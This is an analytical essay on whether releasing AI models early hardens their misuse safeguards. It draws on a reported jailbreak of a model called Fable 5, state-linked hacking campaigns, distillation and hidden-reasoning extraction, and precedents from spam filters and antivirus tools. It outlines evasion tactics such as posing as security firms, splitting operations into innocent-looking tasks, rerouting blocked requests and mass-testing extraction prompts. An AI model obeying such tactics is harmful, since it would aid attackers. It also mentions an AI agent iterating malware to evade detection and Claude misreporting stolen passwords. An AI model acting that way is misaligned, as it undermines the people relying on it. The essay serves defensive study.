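Researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

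The government acted because of national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Fable's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

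Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given anyone new abilities. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking as a precaution.

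This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the government had to decide before anyone had done these tests. When a mistake could be irreversible, it can make sense to act first and investigate afterwards. The order is therefore easier to defend as a temporary precaution than as a judgement that the jailbreak was severe. But it also took both models away from people who were using them to defend software.

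Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The 99% figure is for a known technique. Google found with Gemini 2.5 that a defence's success against old attacks is a poor guide to its success against new ones.

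### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers that the safeguards block but that are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it and considered every reported jailbreak minor.

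Minor jailbreaks are possible because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin* and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simplified example shows how the margin works. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score $\tau$ or more. Suppose too that every truly harmful request scores at least $h$ when nobody disguises it. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score by $\delta$. It can get a harmful request through only if

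$$\delta>h-\tau.$$

Suppose requests scoring at least $h = 80$ are harmful, and the classifier blocks requests scoring at least $\tau = 60$. A disguise that lowers a request's score by 15 points is a minor jailbreak, because it unlocks only requests that would normally score below 75. A 30-point disguise also unlocks some harmful requests. Lowering $\tau$ to 40 prevents both disguises from unlocking harmful requests, but the classifier then also blocks undisguised requests scoring between 40 and 60.

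The developer can therefore harden the classifier in two ways. Training it on a known technique makes that disguise nearly useless but may leave others as effective as before. Widening the margin works even against disguises the developer has never seen, including an expert's, as long as they aren't too strong. Anthropic widened the margin before the launch and trained the classifier on the known technique after Amazon's report.

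A developer can widen the margin without hobbyists, but it needs to know how many false alarms its customers will accept. Nobody can say in advance how well a state could disguise an attack.

In hacking, what counts as harmful also changes. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, such as writing ransomware; high-risk but also made by professional security testers, such as developing exploits; low-risk; and benign, such as debugging. A request to find a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models can easily find that vulnerability, and high-risk otherwise. A classifier can hardly determine this from the wording of the request, and the answer can change when a competitor releases a better model.

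### A severity scale and what it leaves unfixed

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its total score on four criteria.

| Criterion | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can do the same |
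| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic can raise the level that the scores produce, for example when it has no quick fix, but cannot lower it.

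A jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for severity today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A jailbreak can also become more severe over time, because a trick that unlocks nothing useful in this year's model may unlock a great deal in next year's if it still works. Early deployment is supposed to let developers find and fix such tricks while they are harmless. But a developer that ranks its repairs by current severity will fix the harmless ones last. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it weakens the claim that hobbyists' discoveries will be repaired before they matter. Anthropic did repair the Amazon jailbreak, which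 it considered minor, but it did so while the government was keeping the model off the market.

The scale also underrates a jailbreak that a state has found and kept secret. The jailbreak scores nothing for discoverability if finding it took months of specialist work, and little for ease if using it takes skilled operators. Those low scores make sense for predicting how fast it will spread to other attackers, but the danger from a state that already has it and employs the operators depends only on capability gain and breadth.

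An attack found by a hobbyist is most relevant to high-stakes threats when it works broadly or gets past a defense that a state would also have to beat. By Anthropic's account, the attack Pliny claimed to have found meets neither condition. The word-swapping attacks in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge meet the second, because they helped expose a weakness in how the classifiers process a conversation. Such an attack can be valuable to know about even if the answer it unlocks is harmless, and a score based on capability gain would not reflect that value.

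### State-linked hackers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

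The group got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Hobbyists use both tricks, and most of the group's hacking tools were free and publicly available. Its resources showed in the software it built to connect those tools to Claude and run many operations at once. Claude sometimes hindered the group, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

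This is a problem for the early-deployment argument, because the public had been jailbreaking chatbots with role-play for years and a state could still do it. Training can't easily fix this weakness, because real security testers make the same requests and are telling the truth. Anthropic has since begun to rely more on checking who its users are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme that lets professional defenders keep using Claude for the riskier kinds of security work.

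Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in one year. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation.

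The Chinese group scored 100, but it used 30 recognised hacking techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it had Claude chain the techniques together with little human help. These results come only from attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and more skilled attackers may have been better at hiding.

By the following year, lone attackers were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, operators whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage pursued more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents tested their malware against security products and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it. In another, a French-speaking activist working alone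 attacked political parties and media organisations for a month, using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it.

None of these hackers used Fable or Mythos. They worked with less capable Claude models, which also had weaker safeguards against hacking.

### Going around the safeguards

Several of the users described in the September 2026 report avoided strong safeguards instead of breaking them. One platform gave virologists, some of them at military institutions, access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude's classifiers blocked requests about making a virus more dangerous, the platform's developer arranged to send such requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Another researcher used two of Claude's weakest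 models to plan risky work on bird flu, because the classifiers on the stronger models blocked it. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm.

AI companies also attacked Claude to copy its abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic forbids competitors from doing this with Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which used over 3,500 fake accounts at the peak. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

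Another lab wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. It sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. This kind of search defeats even very good defences, because a defence that stopped 99.9% of 12,000 techniques would still let 12 through.

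The case of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is more encouraging because Fable's safeguards drove away a well-resourced attacker. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

But Zhipu needed many good answers and could get them from other models. A state that needed a few answers only Fable could give would have more reason to persist. The case also doesn't show how much of Fable's protection came from earlier public attacks and how much came from the staff and wider safety margin that Anthropic added before the launch. Anthropic also has a stake in these stories, because it competes with the companies it accuses and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls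 against China.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally made for security testers, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups used the most prominent of these programs. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, though they worked faster and more persistently.

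Someone running an open model on their own computer isn't subject to the developer's classifiers or account bans. The rise in misuse of open models therefore limits how much those safeguards can help, but it isn't evidence that they fail when attacked.

### Why states use simple methods

Most of these attackers got past safeguards with methods a hobbyist could have used. They lied about their purpose, split up their requests, or bought new accounts. The labs that extracted Claude's reasoning went further, mainly by searching more systematically. Otherwise, money and staff affected the scale of the operations and the software around the model.

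This gives some support to the case for early deployment. If states use the same methods as hobbyists, developers can learn about those methods from the public, and a defence that stops them will inconvenience states too.

However, as in Böhme and Moore's model, an attacker has no reason to use a harder method while an easier one works. The methods in these reports show what it took to get past the safeguards of the time, not the most that a state could do. Anthropic reports that as it got better at preventing distillation, the labs developed more techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning. Developers should therefore expect states to use better methods once the simple ones stop working.

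### What developers and attackers learned

Anthropic learned things from public release that it could hardly have learned from private testing, including how often its safeguards obstructed ordinary work. Testers can write sample questions, but a developer needs real users to find out what millions of people actually ask. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company adjusted the biology classifier after the launch so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests. A more precise classifier also helps with security, because blocking fewer harmless requests elsewhere lets a developer keep a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones.

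Anthropic also learned how attackers organise their work. After studying the banned accounts, it expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk attackers, and began developing ways to detect long chains of automated actions. These lessons might well carry over to new models, since they concern what attackers do with a model more than how they word a prompt. But they came largely from criminals and spies who were already doing serious damage, whereas the argument for early deployment depends on developers learning from mistakes that do little harm.

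The Amazon jailbreak is a poor example of something only the public could find, because Amazon is a Glasswing partner whose researchers Anthropic could have asked to attack Fable 5 before launch.

Attackers learned from the released models as well. They tried several companies' models and found out which had the weakest safeguards. By 2026, the way of working that the Chinese group pioneered in 2025 had spread to every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated. Free software that reproduces much of it helped it spread. Years of access also gave these attackers practice in building tools around a model, and they can connect the same tools to a more capable one.

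Distillation does more lasting damage because Anthropic can keep hardening Claude but can't fix a model that someone else has trained on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, such a model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards and can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject.

Whether these gains outweigh the losses depends on the model. When a developer released an early model that could do little harm, it gave away little and learned a lot about its users. Each month that a model like Fable 5 is available also gives attackers and competitors something valuable.

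### Releasing in stages

A developer has options between keeping a model private and giving it to everyone. It can restrict the most dangerous version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or the whole model for a while, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies its most capable model's hacking abilities before the wider public gets access. Guru and colleagues say this helps the company design safeguards before attackers have those abilities. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. But Glasswing partners are looking for holes in software, not in Claude's safeguards, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to attack. Their experience therefore shows much more about what the model can do than about how well Fable's classifiers would resist attacks by a state.

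Restricting access also gives attackers a reason to target the people who have it. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed, though it stole other access keys from an AI vendor. As more outside partners receive a restricted model, its security depends on more organisations.

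OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. At the US government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of trusted partners. The government was reportedly worried about hacking, as it had been with Fable. OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" and, according to the Center for AI Safety, said such a process should not "become the long-term default". This fits OpenAI's general view that developers learn by deploying, but it later released Astra's hacking skills in stages too.

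A defence that holds against experts also holds against hobbyists, but not the reverse, so it makes sense for a developer to have skilled people attack the complete safeguards before releasing the model to the public. Some weaknesses will still appear only after release, because no small group thinks of everything, but they are less likely to be ones that an expert would have found in a week.

Anthropic moved in this direction after June. It promised to give the US government early access to new models and their safeguards, and invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The government's early access allows a fuller test than Glasswing does, because it includes the safeguards the public version will have.

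### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as calling the classifiers "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks more capable models need.

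In a separate decision, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei described this decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

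The pause on releases counts against a strong version of the early-deployment argument, which holds that defences will be ready when the dangerous model arrives. Anthropic had years of experience with public jailbreaks, two generations of Constitutional Classifiers and detailed records of real attackers. It still judged that its classifiers were not good enough for the models it wanted to release next, which suggests that whatever protection carried over from earlier models was insufficient.

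The earlier work may still have helped, but not enough, and Anthropic might have needed a far longer pause without it. Testing this would require comparing how hard the new models are to break with and without the inherited classifiers, and Anthropic has published no such comparison. The decision may also have had other causes. After the events of June, for example, Anthropic had reason to fear that releasing a model with a weakness would lead to another government order.

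In one respect, the pause follows from the argument for early deployment. Altman argued for learning through release on the grounds that the stakes are still relatively low. That reason no longer applies once a developer believes that a single serious failure could be catastrophic. The blogger thezvi had supported iterative deployment on the condition that developers use it partly to find out when to stop, and Anthropic can claim to have done that.

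But a developer can't tell from the argument where the limit is. The argument also assumes that safeguards will improve about as fast as models do. Amodei (2026) had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. If he is right, a company can learn from every release while its safeguards still fall further behind its models.

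During the pause, Anthropic can keep learning from attacks on the models it has already released, but those attacks can't show what someone could do with abilities that only the newer models have. To assess the newer models, which are its most dangerous, Anthropic relies on private testing and on outside evaluators to whom it has given employee-like access. Early deployment was supposed to improve on these methods.

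Critics want more than a pause by one company. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction" but thinks companies should stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, and hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices. Whether they do matters a great deal for misuse, because attackers can switch to another company's model, as Zhipu did.

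## Spam filtering as a precedent

Email providers have hardened spam filters against real attackers for over 25 years, far longer than anyone has defended chatbots. Most of these attackers send one advertisement to millions of people, but a few are careful fraudsters who write a single message to one company's accountant. Filters trained mostly on bulk spam have to deal with both, so email is a long-running test of whether defenses built against common attackers also work against more careful ones.

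### From word lists to learned models

*Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) reports that spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 90%. Early filters looked for words common in spam, so spammers disguised those words. According to eWeek, one trick was to write each letter as an HTML code. The recipient's email program displayed "Viagra", but a keyword filter could compare only the codes with its list.

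Statistical filters replaced the fixed list with weights learned from examples. A *naive Bayes* filter, the standard type in the early 2000s, gives a message with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ a score based on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

and blocks the message if the score is too high. Words that are common in ordinary mail lower the score, so spammers began padding their messages with them. By 2006, filters easily saw through disguised text. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes how spammers then moved their text into pictures, and altered the pictures when filter makers responded.

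Filters also came to rely on evidence outside the text. Many check whether the sending computer is on a shared blacklist of known spam sources. Spammers moved from sending mail directly to relaying it through other people's badly secured computers, and later to *botnets*, networks of computers they had hijacked. A spammer can reword a message with almost no effort, but has to find another computer once the old one is blacklisted. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to judge an account by its history as well as its latest prompt.

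Google added a neural network to Gmail's filter in 2015. In 2024, it added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, this model blocked 20% more spam than before.

### A filter that expects an attacker

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer loses one point for each word added or replaced and gains 20 if the message gets through, so changing up to 20 words is worthwhile. The spammer also knows the filter's weights and makes the fewest changes that will get the message past it.

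The defender's answer is to assume that spam arrives already disguised. If $A(x)$ is what the spammer turns message $x$ into, the probability of receiving $x'$ as spam is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into the message it is checking. Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

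| What the spammer does | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words to messages, the ordinary filter failed completely, and the new one did as well as if nobody had attacked. But the new filter had an exact description of the spammer's method and costs, so the results show hardening against a known attack, not how the filter would handle a trick its designers hadn't thought of. The test also made the unrealistic assumption that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and showed that attackers can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to get around them.

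When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep responding to each other, they never reached a stable outcome. Spammers added words that the filter counted as signs of legitimate email, then dropped them once the filter stopped counting them that way. With no spam using them, the words soon counted as signs of legitimate email again, and spammers went back to them. The filter's performance swung between two levels, although in every round it beat a filter designed without considering the attacker. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round, so keeping the older spam in the training data would probably have reduced the swings.

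### Which tricks died out

Real spammers also abandon tricks and return to them. In 2006, Pu and Webb studied how often 495 tests in SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, matched spam over several years. Each test looks for a sign of spam, such as a particular way of disguising a word. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that the study found 236 of the signs (48%) died out or nearly did, 64 (13%) persisted to the end of the period, and 195 (39%) fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

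Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 other spam messages and found that 51% of the signs died out and 31% persisted. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Their results are harder to interpret because they also counted signs that were absent all along as having died out.

Spammers may abandon a trick because filters catch it or for some other reason. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) tried to separate these explanations by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Disguises based on HTML became common in 2003 and began to decline at the end of that year. SpamAssassin gained its rules against them only in June 2004, so other filters or other causes must have started the decline. Illegal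 characters in the subject line became more common after SpamAssassin began detecting them, and declined only after 2008.

Most tricks did become rarer once a new version detected them, but each version's new rules also matched less and less of the spam that came later. The 2009 version was too recent to judge. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues counted matching rules, and a filter can still block a message that matches fewer of them. They also switched off the blacklists, so their results concern only message content.

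By 2009, SpamAssassin's developers had removed 253 of the 636 rules in the 2007 version. The following year, the share of spam that the 2007 version detected best rose again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the rules were gone and revived an old tactic. An AI developer that stops testing for old jailbreaks because nobody uses them similarly risks attackers reviving them.

Spam-filtering rules quickly became outdated, but the routine of collecting new spam and writing new rules lasted. This is better evidence that organisations improve at defence than that a particular defence stays strong.

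### What 99.9% measures

That routine has worked very well against bulk spam. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google reports in a security whitepaper that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. A list of yesterday's documents would miss most of today's, so the filter must be generalising.

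In 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the email in the average Gmail inbox. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) reported this as the share of spam blocked, which is a different measure. The two are close for Gmail because so much of its incoming mail is spam, 50% to 70% according to Google figures reported in ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. If 60% of incoming messages are spam and 0.1% of those reaching the inbox are spam, the filter has blocked about 99.93% of spam. If only 5% of incoming messages were spam, the same inbox percentage would mean the filter had blocked about 98%.

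Either measure requires an estimate of the spam that got through, which the filter can't count because it didn't recognise it. User reports help, and in 2024 Google cited them as evidence of progress, saying that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. But someone who believes a fake invoice has no reason to report it, so the most convincing frauds are the most likely to be missing from the count.

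Even if the 99.9% figure is accurate, roughly 10,000 unwanted messages would still reach inboxes every minute, or 14 million a day. Nearly all of them do no harm. But the percentage counts an advertisement for pills and a request to wire $6 million as one message each, so it doesn't measure how well Gmail protects people against wire fraud.

### Cutting off the spammers' income

Bulk spam earns so little per email that filters could hurt spammers without stopping every message. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured these earnings by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet, and following about 1.5% of its output. One campaign for an online pharmacy sent 347.6 million emails in 19 days and made 28 sales, or about one per 12.5 million emails.

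If each sale earns the spammer $50, the campaign makes a profit only when a million emails cost less than $4 to send. If a better filter halves the number that arrive, the limit falls to $2. A defence that only raises the attacker's costs can therefore put a bulk spammer out of business.

Spammers also need a way to collect the money. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed the trade from the email to the payment, and bought goods from the advertised shops to see who processed the cards. Only a few banks did, and one in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of the researchers' purchases. Spammers can replace a blocked web address far more easily than they can replace a bank willing to take their business. When Visa later put pressure on such merchants, one person in the trade complained that some programmes were lucky to get half their payments through.

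This makes it harder to credit the filters with all of the success against spam. Gmail's filter handles the spam that people still find worth sending, and card companies and police have some influence over what is worth sending. For AI misuse, the equivalent of payment controls would be a control on something the attacker needs besides the model's answer. For example, sellers of synthetic DNA can screen orders. The payment controls themselves would do nothing against a state, because it isn't trying to sell anything.

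### Targeted fraud

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains why mass and targeted attackers behave differently. A *scalable* attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. Once a spammer has the equipment, sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million. A *targeted* attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and pays only if the attacker can identify victims worth much more than average. Most people have too little money to be worth the effort, which helps explain why so many get by with poor security.

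Companies are a different matter, since anyone can look up which ones are rich and often who runs their finances. In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or lawyer, sometimes from that person's real account, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest American losses, compared here with those from ordinary phishing:

| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss |
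|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | About $1,100 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | About $123,000 |

Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while losses from business email compromise barely changed, going from $2.95 billion to $2.77 billion to $3.05 billion. CyberScoop points out that these totals include only crimes reported to the FBI. The categories also overlap, since a phishing email can be the first step in a larger fraud. Even so, we would expect this pattern if filters had become better at stopping bulk attacks but not targeted ones.

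Targeted fraud is hard to filter partly because it is rare. A company might receive a million emails a month and use a filter that catches 80% of bad messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. If half the mail is bulk spam, the filter catches 400,000 spam messages and wrongly flags 500 good ones. If only five of the million are targeted frauds and the rest are good, it catches four frauds and wrongly flags about 1,000 good messages. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, someone has to check 250 false alarms for every fraud it catches. A targeted fraud may also contain nothing suspicious, since a fake invoice can differ from a real one only in the account number.

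Much of the protection therefore comes later. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases of various kinds of fraud, and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. In one case, a home buyer in Missouri acted on a fake email in March and wired over $1.3 million to a bank account. Scammers were also deceiving the account's owner, and wanted $1 million passed on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money. Filters had stopped neither email, but the lesson from the first attack protected a later victim with more to lose, because both attacks depended on the same account.

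AI may erode Herley's distinction by making it easy to write a different message to each victim. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to produce thousands of conversations that all look different. In 2025, victims mentioned AI in only 135 complaints about business email compromise, which involved $30 million in losses, but many people can't tell whether a scammer used it.

### How far the comparison goes

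Spam filters improved under conditions that were close to ideal for learning. Spammers sent a steady supply of examples, users labelled many of them, and missing one spam message did little harm. Dalvi and colleagues called such a miss "a relatively insignificant event" and gave it a penalty of 1, against 10 to 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email. A provider could therefore miss a new trick thousands of times while learning to recognise it.

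Hobbyists' jailbreaks are much like ordinary spam. Many people copy them, most do little harm, and a developer can collect plenty of examples, so the spam precedent gives good reason to expect developers to become very good at stopping them. A state's secret jailbreak is more like the email to the accountant, because there are few examples to learn from and missing one can do serious harm. The state's jailbreak may be an even worse problem. Business email compromise is rare for any one company, but it happens often enough across the United States for banks and the FBI to learn from it, whereas a state that uses a model to help build a weapon might need to succeed only once.

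The economic limits Herley describes don't protect against such an attacker. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, a later paper, argues that many technically possible attacks never happen because they wouldn't be profitable, but it limits this argument to criminals who want money from ordinary internet users. States have other motives. Antivirus tools, which like spam filters were developed mainly in response to mass attacks, missed some of the malware that states wrote.

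AI developers have some advantages over email providers. They can refuse one in a hundred harmless questions about dangerous viruses, whereas an email provider can't block that share of legitimate messages, because people would miss job offers and hospital appointments. Help with a biological weapon also takes pages of recognisably dangerous text, while a fraudulent email can work without containing anything harmful. The record of targeted fraud is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide for biology. It fits hacking better, because harmful and harmless hacking requests look so alike.

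## Malware and software vulnerabilities as a precedent

Fraudsters who target one company's accountant take more care than spammers, but few have a state's money and staff. Computer security has a longer record of defending against states. States write malicious software, or *malware*, and break into computers through *vulnerabilities*, flaws in ordinary programs that let an attacker do things the programmers never intended. Defenders have learned about both mainly from common criminals and independent researchers, so this history gives some idea of how well those lessons protect against a state.

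### What antivirus tools learned from common malware

MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012) describes how antivirus software compares the code and behaviour of programs with a database of *signatures*, which are patterns taken from known malware. Security companies keep adding signatures as they study reports of new malware, so the first few victims of a new virus supply the information that protects everyone else.

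This works well against criminals who need thousands of victims. A state may write malware for only a handful of computers, so few victims can report it, and those few may not notice anything wrong.

Stuxnet, the best-known example, targeted the computers that ran Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread undetected for more than a year, and was found only because a company in Belarus examined some Iranian computers that were having problems. Duqu, a related program, also went undetected for over a year. Flame, which infected computers in Iran and elsewhere, went undetected for at least two years.

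In June 2012, Mikko Hypponen, the chief research officer of the antivirus company F-Secure, published an account of these failures. He thought a Western intelligence agency had probably written all three programs. When Iranian analysts told him about Flame, F-Secure searched its archive and found samples from 2010 and 2011. Automated systems had collected them but never flagged them for a person to examine. Other companies had even older samples. Antivirus companies had also missed an earlier piece of malware that exploited one of the same vulnerabilities as Stuxnet.

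So the industry had the evidence but didn't recognise it. An AI developer could likewise have a state's jailbreak in its logs and miss it among millions of ordinary conversations.

Hypponen gives two main reasons for the failures. First, the attackers had apparently tested their malware against all the relevant antivirus products before using it, and could keep changing it until none of them detected it. Second, the malware didn't look like the work of criminals. Malware authors often scramble their code to hide what it does, which can itself arouse suspicion, but Stuxnet and Duqu carried digital signatures that made them look like trustworthy software, and Flame used so many standard components that it resembled a business database. A tool tuned to detect the ways criminals hide their code may not help against an attacker who doesn't use those methods.

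AI developers have an advantage over antivirus vendors. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and test malware against it in private, but a commercial chatbot's classifiers run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can see every test. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers set off many flags for this reason. An attacker can avoid being seen only by practising on a copy of the classifiers or on a similar system.

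Hypponen concluded that consumer antivirus products protect people against everyday malware, but not well against malware from a rich state. For serious targets, he recommended adding other layers, such as network monitoring and allowing only approved programs to run. A list of approved programs doesn't depend on what past malware looked like, so it can stop an attack unlike any seen before.

We can't infer from three famous failures how often antivirus tools stop state malware, since blocked attacks rarely make the news. Researchers can measure vulnerabilities better, because they can count them and check whether two people have found the same one.

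### How many of a state's secret flaws other people find

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Governments keep some of these secret to use for spying. If independent researchers soon find the same flaws, the makers will fix them and governments will no longer be able to use them. If researchers mostly find other flaws, their work does much less to stop the spying.

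In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon studied this overlap for RAND, an American research institute, using data that outsiders rarely see. A private research group, which Ablon treats as a stand-in for a state, supplied information on 207 vulnerabilities it had exploited or tried to exploit between 2002 and 2016. Ablon divided those years into intervals and measured the share of the group's secret flaws that became public in each. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

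Ablon also estimated that flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

These figures don't quite agree with the 5.7%. If a flaw is equally likely to become public in any year, an average life of 6.9 years means that the share still secret after $t$ years is

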